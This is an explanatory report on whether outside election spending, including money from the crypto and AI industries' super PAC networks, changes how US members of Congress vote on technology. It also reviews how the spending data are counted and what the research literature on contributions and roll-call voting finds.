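# Does outside election spending change how legislators vote on technology?

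## What outside spending is and four ways it could change a vote

Outside spending is money that anyone other than the candidates' own campaigns spends to influence an election. In the United States, much of this money pays for advertising, and the amount spent has grown quickly. Goodliffe and Herrnson, in *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections*, count $62.6 million of independent spending by super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums) in the 2010 elections and almost $4.1 billion in 2024. Super PACs spent $9.2 billion over the whole period, 65% of it on races for the two chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate.

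Businesses mostly avoided running super PACs at first. They registered only 22 of the super PACs active in congressional elections from 2010 to 2016, which made less than 3% of the spending. Goodliffe and Herrnson suggest two reasons: a super PAC is not allowed to plan its spending with the officeholders whom a company's lobbyists want to befriend, and election advertising can anger lawmakers, shareholders and customers. Many executives gave to super PACs that other people ran. The technology industry has since taken a more direct approach. The cryptocurrency industry has Fairshake, its main super PAC network. Artificial intelligence (AI) money goes through Leading the Future, which favours light regulation and one national rulebook, and through its rival Public First, which favours stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Donors to such groups expect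 friendlier laws, but how often their money produces them is an open question.

### The kinds of money

A direct contribution goes to a candidate's own campaign, which decides how to use it, and the law limits its size. For the 2025–2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to the law firm Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The primary, in which voters choose a party's nominee, counts separately from the general election, so one person could give a candidate up to $7,000. A traditional political action committee (PAC), which pools limited gifts and passes them on, could give $5,000 per election if it qualified as a "multicandidate" committee, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025). Corporations may not contribute to candidates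 from their own funds, a ban that dates from 1907 and that Congress extended to labour unions in 1947.

The law does not limit the size of an independent expenditure. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, gives two tests for one in *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee*. The message must expressly call for the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate, and the spender must not coordinate it with a candidate, a party or their agents. "Vote against Smith" passes the first test. "Call Smith and tell her to stop" probably does not, although paying to run either message is outside spending and may hurt Smith.

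A super PAC is a type of organisation, while an independent expenditure is a type of spending. *Expert Report of Adam Bonica, Ph.D*, which the Stanford political scientist wrote as a paid expert witness, lists how super PACs differ from traditional PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums and accept corporate and union money, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate with candidates or parties. Some committees, however, now keep two separate bank accounts, one for limited contributions to candidates and one for unlimited independent spending. Goodliffe and Herrnson put these hybrids at 18% of super PACs in 2024.

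Super PACs may not coordinate their advertisements with campaigns, but they can get around this rule through a well-known practice called "redboxing". A campaign or party posts a public web page with the messages it wants on television, the voters they should reach, the best timing and some flattering footage. A super PAC then uses the page to make an advertisement close to the one the campaign wanted. This doesn't break the coordination rule because the two sides haven't spoken to each other.

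Some nonprofit organisations also spend on elections without having to name their donors publicly, which is why critics call their spending "dark money". Super PACs must disclose their donors (Political Law Briefing, 2025). But when such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the public record does not show who funded the nonprofit. By Bonica's figures, these nonprofits' spending rose from $184.4 million in 2010 to $338.4 million in 2012, then fell below $200 million in each of the next two election cycles. Super PACs raised $1.79 billion in 2016 alone, so most of the known money was in groups that report their donors.

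### How the limits went

The present law starts from *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 ruling in which the Supreme Court let Congress limit contributions but not independent expenditures. In reasoning the FEC quotes, the Court said that spending not arranged with the candidate may help little, "may prove counterproductive", and carries less danger of a quid pro quo, a trade of money for official favours. After *Buckley*, a rich individual could buy unlimited advertisements, but corporations and unions could not, and a group that pooled its members' money could accept no more than $5,000 from each member.

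Two rulings in 2010 removed those remaining barriers. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free to viewers shortly before the 2008 presidential primaries. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, decided on 21 January 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations. The ban on corporate contributions to candidates and the disclosure rules survived, according to the FEC's summary. On 26 March, a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else. It therefore struck down the $5,000 cap on those gifts, though the FEC notes that the group still had to register and report. These rulings led to super PACs. *Citizens United* also voided similar bans in some states while leaving other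 states' laws untouched, and researchers have used this difference as a natural experiment on who wins elections.

Both rulings rest on the view that independent expenditures do not cause corruption or its appearance. Corruption here means something close to a bargain. A member of Congress who changes a vote out of fear of attack ads, without any bargain, has been influenced but not corrupted in this sense. Outside spending could therefore change votes without contradicting the Court's view.

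The law is still changing. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments over Maine's cap on contributions to super PACs, as Miller (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*. In June the Supreme Court had ended the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Those limits were $63,600 for House races in most states and up to nearly $4 million for Senate races, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that parties can now funnel large contributions to individual candidates. Contributions to the parties are still capped. In 2025–2026 one person may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, plus further sums for special accounts.

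### What it means to change a vote

In a roll-call vote, the chamber records each member's choice. Congress also decides many matters by voice vote or unanimous consent, which leave no record of how each member voted. In this report, a technology vote is a roll call on a bill or amendment whose main subject is the rules for a technology or the industry that sells it. One example is the July 2025 House vote on the GENIUS Act, which passed 308 to 122 and set federal rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens that issuers tie to the value of the dollar.

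The best-known AI example came in the same month, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation out of a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep the ban. Senator Ted Cruz had championed it among his colleagues and then voted to remove it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Senators' votes therefore don't always match their views, and this tally understates support for the ban.

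The task is to estimate how many votes would have gone the other way without the money. Suppose a bill passes by 60 to 40 and would have passed by 56 to 44 without the money. The money changed four votes but not the result. If the bill had passed by 51 to 49, the same four votes would have decided it. Four is also a net figure, because the money might have won over six members and driven away two, perhaps because voters resented the advertising.

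"Had the money not been spent" can mean removing one side's money or both sides'. The answers can differ, because a network might have spent less if its rival had spent nothing. Counting seats instead of people makes sense, since money can change who holds a seat. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, so every estimate depends on finding members, seats or years that can stand in for it. Bonica calls the influence of large donors "notoriously difficult to establish empirically" and blames a shortage of suitable data. He adds that most experts believe the influence exists, which may be right, though their belief doesn't measure it.

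### Four routes from money to votes

The effect most people have in mind is conversion, in which money changes how a sitting member votes. For example, a senator opposes a bill on cryptocurrency exchanges, an industry group then spends $3 million on ads supporting her in her state, and she votes for a nearly identical bill the next year. Evidence of conversion would be a member voting differently on similar questions after the spending, while comparable colleagues who had no such support did not change their votes. The comparison is needed because a whole party can shift at once, for instance when a president takes up an issue.

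Conversion, at least by direct contributions, faces an old objection. Milyo, Primo and Groseclose (2000), quoted by Bonica, compared buying a majority in Congress with small PAC gifts to herding cats. The sums are too small to repay a legislator for the risk, no contract binds anyone to deliver, and rival interests are also paying. Bonica answers that this barrier breaks down once donors may spend without limit. That seems right about the size of the sums, but it doesn't address the missing contract or the rival donors. A super PAC, unlike a contributor, is also not allowed to discuss its spending with the candidate.

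Selection means that money changes who wins a seat, and the winner votes differently than the loser would have. A group might spend $5 million in a primary against a candidate who wants strict AI rules, see her opponent win narrowly, and so turn that seat's vote on the next AI bill from yes to no. The seat's voting record would change, although no individual legislator had changed position. Measuring this effect requires estimating both whether the money decided the race and how the loser would have voted. The money's effect on the race is easy to overstate, because groups often back sitting members, who usually win anyway. Between 2010 and 2016, the super PAC of the National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body, spent more than $24 million supporting 58 sitting members and one candidate for an open seat, Goodliffe and Herrnson report. Wins by candidates who were already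 favoured are weak evidence of selection.

The threat of spending can change a member's vote even if the group spends nothing in that member's race. A House member who watches a colleague lose her seat after a $10 million advertising campaign may drop his support for the bill that the advertisers disliked. If this happens, members on whom the group spent nothing would start to change their votes after a conspicuous defeat, and the change would be strongest among those with most to fear. Comparing funded members with unfunded ones would miss this, and could even suggest the opposite effect, because the group would attack only the members who hold out. The effect of the threat has to be measured against a world in which the group never had the money to spend, since there was no spending in the member's own race to remove.

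Members may also fear losing support they already have. Bonica cites the widely reported revolt of late 2017, when top Republican donors threatened to withhold contributions unless the party's agenda moved forward. This is stronger evidence of pressure than of changed positions, since donors and members largely wanted the same agenda and the pressure may mainly have sped it up.

Agenda control is influence over which bills and amendments reach a vote, how quickly, and what they say. After hearing from a large donor, a committee chair might delete the requirement for outside audits from an AI safety bill before anyone votes on it. The voting record would then show a comfortable majority for the weakened bill, or no roll call at all. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. One of them would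 require developers of advanced AI to accept outside audits and report incidents. Two days earlier, St. George (2026) had reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon, although the House was about to vote on shielding residents from the costs of data centres. These reports don't show that money held the bills back, since most bills die in every Congress and floor time is short. A stalled bill is evidence of influence only when there is some sign of who wanted it stalled and what they could offer or threaten.

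### Friendly giving

Spending and votes can also go together without the spending having changed any votes, because groups often support politicians who already agree with them. Between 2012 and 2016, for example, the super PAC of National Right to Life, an anti-abortion organisation, spent $2.4 million, about 80% to support Republican candidates and 19% to attack Democrats. The candidates it supported would probably vote its way on abortion even without the advertisements.

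Suppose 50 of a chamber's 100 members favour a bill, and a group backs 40 of those 50. If everyone votes as they already intended, all 40 backed members vote yes, compared with 10 of the other 60, or 17%. The gap is 83 percentage points, although the money changed no votes. If the group also backs two opponents of the bill and its money converts both, the gap is still about 83 points.

| | Backed members voting yes | Other members voting yes | Result |
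|---|---|---|---|
| Money changes nothing | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 50–50, a tie |
| Money converts two opponents | 42 of 42 (100%) | 10 of 58 (17%) | 52–48, the bill passes |

The percentages are the same in both rows, but the money made no difference in one and caused the bill to pass in the other. News reports that compare a group's spending with the votes of legislators it favoured can't show which of these happened.

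Knowing where members stood beforehand would settle the question. In the first row, the bill's supporters all voted yes, whether backed or not, so the gap disappears among members with the same starting position. In the second row, two former opponents would stand out. Starting positions have to be inferred from earlier votes, public statements or sponsored bills, which can mislead if a member had already shifted in anticipation of the money. Friendly giving also becomes selection if the advertisements keep a supporter in a seat that an opponent of the bill would otherwise have won. The money then changes a vote even though no member has changed position.

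## Counting the money and choosing the votes

To tell whether outside spending influences votes or just supports members who already agree with the spender, researchers need to know how much was spent for or against each member of Congress and how that member voted. Public records supply most of this data, but researchers must decide which spending and votes to count, and those decisions can change the result.

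### Reading the federal filings

Once a group's independent expenditures in a race pass $10,000, it must report them to the FEC within 48 hours of the advertisement going out. In the last 19 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures file description*, each entry in the public file gives the spender, the candidate, the amount, the date and the firm paid. Codes show whether the spending supported (S) or opposed (O) the candidate and whether the election was a primary, general or special election.

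Adding up all the reported amounts gives too high a total. When a group corrects a report, the original entries stay in the file beside the corrected ones. The group must also report the same spending again in its next regular report, as FEC guidance explains. Suppose a committee reports $400,000 of advertising, corrects the figure to $450,000 and then repeats it in its regular report. It spent $450,000, but the three entries add up to $1.3 million. The FEC now marks entries in its 24- and 48-hour reports as current or past versions, which removes much of the problem. According to the FEC's *Version methodology*, some entries have no mark, for instance because a filer submitted a correction as a new report, and someone has to judge those case by case. Names cause smaller errors because filers supply the candidate's details themselves and sometimes omit the ID number. Filings on one New York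 race list the same man as "BORES" and as "BORES, ALEXANDER".

Money marked "oppose" helps a member when it targets the member's opponent. In an FEC example, an imaginary company called Palm Trees, Inc. pays for one message supporting Martha Washington and another opposing Frances Jones in the same race, and both help Washington. A member's net support is therefore the money for the member and against the opponent, minus the money against the member and for the opponent.

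In the 2026 Ohio Senate race, Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Molly White runs through her newsletter Citation Needed, counted $40.0 million of cryptocurrency and AI money supporting Senator Jon Husted before the general election and $0.1 million opposing him. It also counted $24.0 million against his opponent, Sherrod Brown. Counting that money as support for Husted brings his net support to $63.9 million. An analyst who looked only at entries with his name would have missed more than a third of it.

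A member with $10 million spent on each side has the same net figure, zero, as a member on whom nobody spent, so it's worth keeping the separate sums as well.

An analyst has good reason to count spending on a candidate's primary and general election separately, as the FEC tells committees to do. The opponents are different, and in a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who holds the seat. The analyst also needs the date of each advertisement, because one that runs after a vote can't have caused it, although a promise of the advertisement might have.

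### Tracing committees to a network

The committees' names rarely help identify the network behind them. Think Big and American Mission are the Democratic and Republican arms of Leading the Future, while Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC are the equivalent arms of Public First. The advertisements don't help much either. Think Big ran one praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. Another arm of Leading the Future called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior", according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which analysed more than 300 online video campaigns.

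Transfers between committees help show which ones belong together. In the second quarter of 2026, the Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Citation Needed's *Networks* combines such transfers with other FEC filings and press reports to group committees. Transformer groups committees that share funding, according to its *About This Tracker*. Once the committees are grouped, the analyst should count only what they spent on candidates, because adding up what each one raised would count the $3.3 million twice.

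Networks can also overlap. In one Citation Needed count, the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future had both spent in 15 races, always supporting the same candidate. They share strategists and backers. For those 15 candidates, nobody can separate the effect of AI money from that of cryptocurrency money by looking at who received it.

Nonprofits leave two further gaps because they can usually keep most of their donors private and because their spending on lobbying or issue advertisements doesn't enter the independent expenditure file. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, left nonprofits out of a count for Newsweek and called the result probably "the tip of the iceberg".

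Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, shows why election money is hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it go to elections. The nonprofit also gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios. Outsiders can't see whose money that was, and a gift that can't be spent on elections can still free up other money for that purpose.

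Even reported spending can be hard to follow. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. If the filings list those companies as the firms paid, readers can still see the amounts and candidates but not which firms made the advertisements.

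### One race, several totals

The 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, drew the largest fight between the two AI networks. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Sledge, citing FEC records in The Intercept, reported that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, or about $23 million in total.

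The counts agree on the money spent against Bores, which Citation Needed puts at $8.16 million, so they must differ on the money spent supporting him. Subtracting the $8.16 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13.1 million for Public First, nearly $2 million less than Stan's figure.

The most likely reason is that Stan's figure includes a group outside the network. Dream NYC, a pro-Bores super PAC that began with a large donation from one Anthropic employee, appears to have spent about $1.8 million. Adding this to Public First's share gives almost exactly $15 million, which would be the total for super PACs linked to Anthropic. The figure may instead cover the wrong candidates. By Citation Needed's count, Public First spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats in all races, including at least $1.6 million for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Axios' *AI influence network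 takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported Public First's support for Foushee. Either way, $21.3 million is the better figure for the two networks.

Other counts are higher because they include more groups. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) also includes Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, a super PAC created by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Fortune (2026) reached a similar total.

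The date of the count makes an even larger difference. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed about a third of the final sum. Two weeks later, six days before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported nearly twice the tracker's figure.

| Count | When | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
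| Transformer | Early June | $4.17m | $5.50m | $9.67m |
| Brown and colleagues | 17 June | Over $7m | Over $10m, plus $3.5m pledged | Over $17m |
| Nguyen | 23 June, primary day | $8.15m | $19.4m | $27.83m |
| Fortune | 26 June | $8m | $19m | $27m |
| Citation Needed | After the primary | $8.16m | $19.22m | $27.37m |
| Sledge, two networks only | 29 October | About $8.2m (implied) | About $13.1m (implied) | $21.3m |
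| Stan | 5 November | Over $8.1m | About $15m | About $23m |

Nguyen's two subtotals add up to about $0.3 million less than the stated total. A fourth group's $250,000 pledge for Bores may account for most of the difference.

Which total to use depends on the question. To estimate whether outside money decided the primary, the larger total is the better start, though even that leaves out groups with no link to technology. To test whether one network gets the votes it wants, that network's money should be counted separately. Netting the spending for and against Bores would give Bores about $11 million of friendly "AI money" and hide that the groups wanted opposite laws. The attacks on Bores presumably helped the winner, Micah Lasher, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan. Counting the $8 million as support for Lasher would wrongly make Leading the Future look like an ally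 whose support failed to win Lasher's vote.

### Choosing votes that can show something

A vote helps measure the effect of outside spending only if otherwise similar members voted differently. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI regulation doesn't help, because funded and unfunded senators voted the same way. The vote still mattered politically. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the industry turned to elections after losing that fight in Congress.

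Strict party-line votes have a similar problem, but the data look more like evidence that funding affects votes. Suppose a bill passes 53 to 47, with every member of the majority party in favour and everyone else against, and a group had funded 30 of the majority and 5 of the minority. Of the 35 funded members, 86% voted yes, compared with 35% of the other 65. But party explains the whole gap, because funded and unfunded members of the same party voted identically.

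The best votes to study are those that split a party. The House passed the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law, by 308 to 122. Neither party holds 308 seats, so members of both voted yes, and the 122 no votes mean that at least one party split. An analyst can then ask whether outside spending helps explain which of that party's members voted yes.

The analyst also needs to know how the group spending the money wanted members to vote. The best evidence is a letter, testimony or press statement in which the group took a position on the bill before the vote. Lobbying reports are less helpful because they list the bills a company lobbied on but need not state its position. A group's broad goals can also mislead. Leading the Future backs candidates who favour a national AI framework, but a bill could create one and still let states pass stricter laws. The group might oppose that bill while supporting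 one that overrides state laws. The analyst therefore has to match each position to the exact text that members voted on, and an amendment may need a different label from the final bill.

### Why a scorecard can't prove influence

Many groups save analysts this work by grading politicians. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that the exchange Coinbase launched, gives letter grades for politicians' records on cryptocurrency. These grades are useful for finding out who agrees with a group, but they are poor evidence that a super PAC's funding worked if the super PAC used them to choose whom to fund.

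If a group grades members on ten past votes and supports everyone who voted its way at least eight times, the members it funds will have higher scores than everyone else before it spends any money. Axios reported in April 2026 that Innovation Council Action, which opposes heavy AI regulation, planned to choose its targets with a scorecard of lawmakers. Those scores could not later count as evidence of the group's influence.

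Newsweek's AI Policy Scores avoid this circularity because Newsweek isn't a super PAC. They rate members of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster). On data centres, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Rouhandeh compared the scores with the money and found that the only Democrat with more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, Ritchie Torres of New York, scored 3.4. The groups may have supported him because he already agreed with them, or their money may have influenced him. His score can't show what he thought before most of the money arrived, because Newsweek published the scores in September and Transformer had already recorded $982,690 of support for him by early June. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received more pro-AI money than anyone else in Rouhandeh's count, had no score because she had joined the Senate only in July.

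An analyst can still use scorecard grades from before the spending began as a starting point, and compare the later votes of funded and unfunded members with the same grade. A strict funding cut-off would make this comparison stronger. If a group funded everyone at 80% and nobody at 79%, members just above and below the cut-off would be nearly alike, so a later difference in their votes would be good evidence of influence. But few members may be near the cut-off, and groups don't have to follow their own rule.

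### Where super PACs choose to spend

Funded members differ from the rest in more than their grades. Goodliffe and Herrnson built a dataset of every significant contribution to and expenditure by a super PAC from 2010 to 2016. About 63% of registered super PACs raised nothing, so the researchers studied those that raised or spent at least $1,000 in a congressional race. These super PACs' spending depended on the type of organisation, the candidate and the state of the race.

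The groups in their examples follow two broad strategies. Groups that want access to lawmakers back incumbents from both parties, especially committee chairs and party leaders, and avoid attacking anyone who might win. The National Association of Realtors, which takes this approach, spent a further $63 million from 2018 to 2024, all on positive advertising. Groups that want to change who holds office concentrate on close races. The Congressional Leadership Fund, which has ties to House Republican leaders, put 98% of its $59.6 million from 2010 to 2016 into negative advertising. Spending aimed at access tends to benefit safe, powerful members, while spending on close races tends to benefit members at risk of losing their seats.

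In *Allocating Unlimited Money*, Rocca and Clay (2021) asked whether the closeness of a race or the power of its incumbent better explains super PAC spending in the four House elections from 2012 to 2018. One analysis covers general-election spending in 1,518 races with one incumbent and estimates how spending changed with each factor while holding the others fixed. Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. Researchers usually treat an effect as real only if the estimate is at least twice its standard error.

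As expected, outside spending was higher in close races. It was lower where the incumbent had won a larger share of the previous vote (an estimate of −0.012, four times its standard error) and higher where the challenger spent more (0.046, nine times its standard error). Leading a committee made no clear difference (−0.066, with a standard error of 0.056), and neither did being a party leader. Members with more extreme voting records drew less money.

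Rocca and Clay conclude that the electoral context strongly determines where super PACs spend. That seems right among the factors they measured, but the whole model explains only 18% of the variation in spending, and only 3% for business super PACs. Other factors mostly determine which members attract industry money, and friendliness to the industry is an obvious candidate.

By late October 2026, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. White (2026) argued in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs went undefeated only in races they were always going to win.

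Simply comparing funded and unfunded members can mislead in more than one direction. Party money goes to members in close seats, who are often moderates and may break with their party on many bills, with or without advertising. Industry money may go to members in safe seats who already favor the industry.

A fairer comparison is between each funded member and unfunded members of the same party who had a similar previous vote share, ideology and record on the subject. Sometimes no such members exist. If a network funded every moderate Democrat who had voted for an earlier cryptocurrency bill, the remaining Democrats would be a poor guide to how those members would have voted without the money. Researchers could not adjust for this statistically without guessing.

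## Estimating whether money changes the votes of sitting members

Most research on money and votes is about whether money changes the votes of sitting members, and most of it measures direct contributions, partly because the FEC has long made data on PAC contributions easy to get. The estimates range from no effect to effects large enough to decide a bill. Much of the difference comes from how well each researcher ruled out the possibility that donors were giving to members who already agreed with them, so an estimate is hard to use without knowing what its author compared.

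### Comparing members with similar politics

The simplest studies use regression, a statistical method that estimates how votes change with money while holding other measured factors, such as party, fixed. In effect, it compares two members of the same party with similar districts and ideology, one of whom received more from an industry. If that member votes the industry's way more often, the method counts the difference as an effect of the money.

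Some of these estimates are very large. The economist Thomas Stratmann studied a 1985 House vote on sugar subsidies and estimated that a $3,000 contribution from sugar PACs made a vote for the industry almost certain. The subsidies survived 267 to 146, but Stratmann calculated that they would have lost 203 to 210 without the contributions. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) point out the strange implication that about $192,000 in contributions would have bought the industry more than $5 billion over five years.

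Companies contribute less than we would expect if votes were that cheap. Of the 500 largest US companies, 40% had no PAC, and the average PAC contribution in the 2000 election was $1,700, though the law allowed $10,000 per candidate. Economists call this Tullock's puzzle, after Gordon Tullock, who raised it in 1972. It is a good reason to distrust the largest estimates, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero, because a company may choose not to contribute for fear of bad publicity or because it can't make a legislator vote as agreed.

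Two surveys of this literature that are often cited against each other reached similar counts. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles and found that in three out of four tests, contributions had no significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, pooled more than 350 tests from over 30 studies and concluded that contributions affected one-third of roll-call votes. Jenkins (2011), in *The Influence of Interest Groups on State Legislative Behavior*, put the share at 25–35%.

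If money never mattered, about one test in 40 would show a significant effect in the expected direction at the usual standard, far fewer than the quarter that did. But donors giving to members who already agree with them can also produce significant results, and researchers probably choose bills on which they expect money to matter. "One-third of votes" means that a third of the roll calls showed some effect, possibly among only a handful of members on each.

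Roscoe and Jenkins also found that studies were less likely to report a significant effect if they included a measure of legislators' ideology or counted more than one source of money. Part of the apparent effect in simpler studies therefore probably came from donors giving to members who already agreed with them. Even the better regressions can't rule this out, because two members with the same ideology score may still disagree about sugar or banking policy. Donors can also give to reward past votes, and a regression that ignores dates will count those gifts as a cause of the votes.

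Studies that count only PAC contributions can also err in the other direction. They measure each member's industry money poorly, which tends to hide a real effect. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2020) note in *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* that PAC contributions made up only 29% of the money spent in House races in 2008.

Party limits how much money can change votes in the House. *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting* (Lalisse, 2022) trained a model on votes to pass bills from 2013 to 2021 and tested it on bills excluded from the training data. Given the text of the bill, the member's party and the sponsor's party, the model predicted 92.4% of individual House votes and 71.9% of Senate votes. Replacing the member's party with a record of the member's donors raised accuracy to 93.2% in the House and 86.3% in the Senate.

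The Senate gain is a large improvement in prediction, but it need not come from influence. A list of donors gives more detail about a senator's views than a party label does. The donor records also cover twelve years, so they include gifts made after many of the votes. The House figure is more useful to a forecaster because it leaves less than 8% of individual votes to be explained by anything other than party and the bill itself. Money might still shape a whole party's position. *Either with Us or Against Us*, a study of business contributions, found that they swayed the members who received them but had a larger effect on the party as a whole. Comparing funded and unfunded members of the same party would miss this party-level effect.

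### Comparing members with themselves

Member fixed effects deal with friendly giving more directly. The method looks only at changes within each member's career, so beliefs that stay the same cancel out. Suppose a member votes with business 70% of the time both in years when she receives $20,000 from companies and in years when she receives $80,000. She may be more pro-business than most of her colleagues, but the extra money did not change how often she sided with business.

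Ansolabehere and colleagues ran this test on House members' scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that grades members from 0 to 100 on 12 to 20 bills in each Congress. With controls for party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points between 1978 and 1994, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs with a change of 6 points. Replacing a member with one from the other party changed the score by more than 30 points. With member fixed effects added, both associations with money disappeared. Scores from five other organisations, including the AFL-CIO union federation, showed the same basic pattern.

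This is strong evidence that contributions don't shift a member's general outlook, but weaker evidence about single bills, because a gift that changed one vote on one clause would barely move an average over 12 to 20 bills. Members whose donors give about the same every year also provide no information about the effect of contributions.

Narrower studies do find effects. *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (Stratmann 2002) compared legislators' votes on financial regulation at different times with the contributions they received at those times. It looked at members who had earlier opposed repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. According to Ferguson and colleagues, it showed that contributions were changing members' minds, even though it counted only those from PACs.

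Sugar is again the clearest case. The House narrowly rejected an amendment to cut back the sugar programme in June 2013, by 206 to 221, and rejected a similar one in May 2018 by 137 to 278. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian (2022) found in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* that the industry's contributions to sitting members had risen by more than 50% after inflation between the two votes. They then examined whether the districts and members that changed sides were those where the money had changed most.

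In the 93 districts whose vote changed, a representative with no sugar industry contributions had about a 75% chance of voting for reform, compared with about 20% for one who had received $15,500. The result also held among the 53 members who voted both times and switched. Sugar contributions rose by about two-thirds to the 47 who moved towards the industry. The other six moved towards reform, so the switchers account for a net 41 of the 69 votes that reform lost. Most of the other lost votes came from districts with a new representative, and the industry had raised its giving by around 300% to the newcomers who opposed reform.

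These figures describe only the districts where the vote changed. The method drops the majority that voted the same way twice, so $15,500 can't be assumed to have the same effect on a typical member. Fixed effects also don't control for anything else that changed along with the money between 2013 and 2018. For example, the industry may have lobbied harder, or party leaders may have pressed members to protect the wider farm bill. The contributions are less likely to be rewards for votes already cast, because the link remained when the researchers counted only contributions made before each vote, though members could have told donors in advance how they planned to vote.

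Grier and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because some measure money and votes more broadly than others. Studies that use broad measures, such as all business money and an overall business score, usually find little influence once they add fixed effects, while those that follow one industry on one issue tend to find some. Jenkins lists other conditions under which scholars expect money to have more influence: the issue is technical, the public isn't paying attention, the parties aren't divided over it, and no other group is paying for the opposite result. Sugar meets most of these conditions. In 2018 its producers gave House members $5.2 million, while the three largest US candy companies, which would gain from cheaper sugar, gave $152,900.

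Attention also seems to matter within the same set of votes. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, studied 666 House roll calls from 2005 to 2018. Members were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position when they had received more money from groups on the other side. The link was significantly stronger when events such as natural disasters distracted the public from politics. Members don't choose when disasters happen, and if groups were only giving to members who already agreed with them, there would be no reason for the link to strengthen at those times. Jenkins, however, found no consistent pattern in three state legislatures. Contributions affected a minority of votes, and the public prominence of the issue explained which ones in only some of the states.

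### Members who no longer need the money

A retiring member has no more campaigns to pay for. If contributions buy votes, the member's voting should drift away from the donors' wishes in the last term, whereas a member who always agreed with the donors should vote as before. *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?* (Bronars and Lott, 1997) applied this test to the 661 House members who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990. By 1990, 91 of them had retired, 97 had left to seek another office and 97 had lost.

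Labour PAC money to retiring members who had received it fell by an average of $16,900 in 1982 dollars, or 84%, and corporate money fell by a similar proportion. The members' votes hardly changed. Retiring members whose labour money fell by more than half moved 0.14 points out of 100 in the unions' favour on the AFL-CIO's index. The only result in the direction that vote-buying predicts was a fall of 4.46 points on a national security group's index, which could have been due to chance.

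These results count against a large effect, but the test is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The standard error on the 0.14-point change was 2.58 points, so the data are consistent with a true fall of about 5 points. That is close to the 6 points that Ansolabehere and colleagues found for labour money before they added fixed effects. Timing also weakens the test. Among members whose announcement date the researchers could find, the average announcement came about a year before the election, so many of the votes in the last term may have come before the member had decided to leave.

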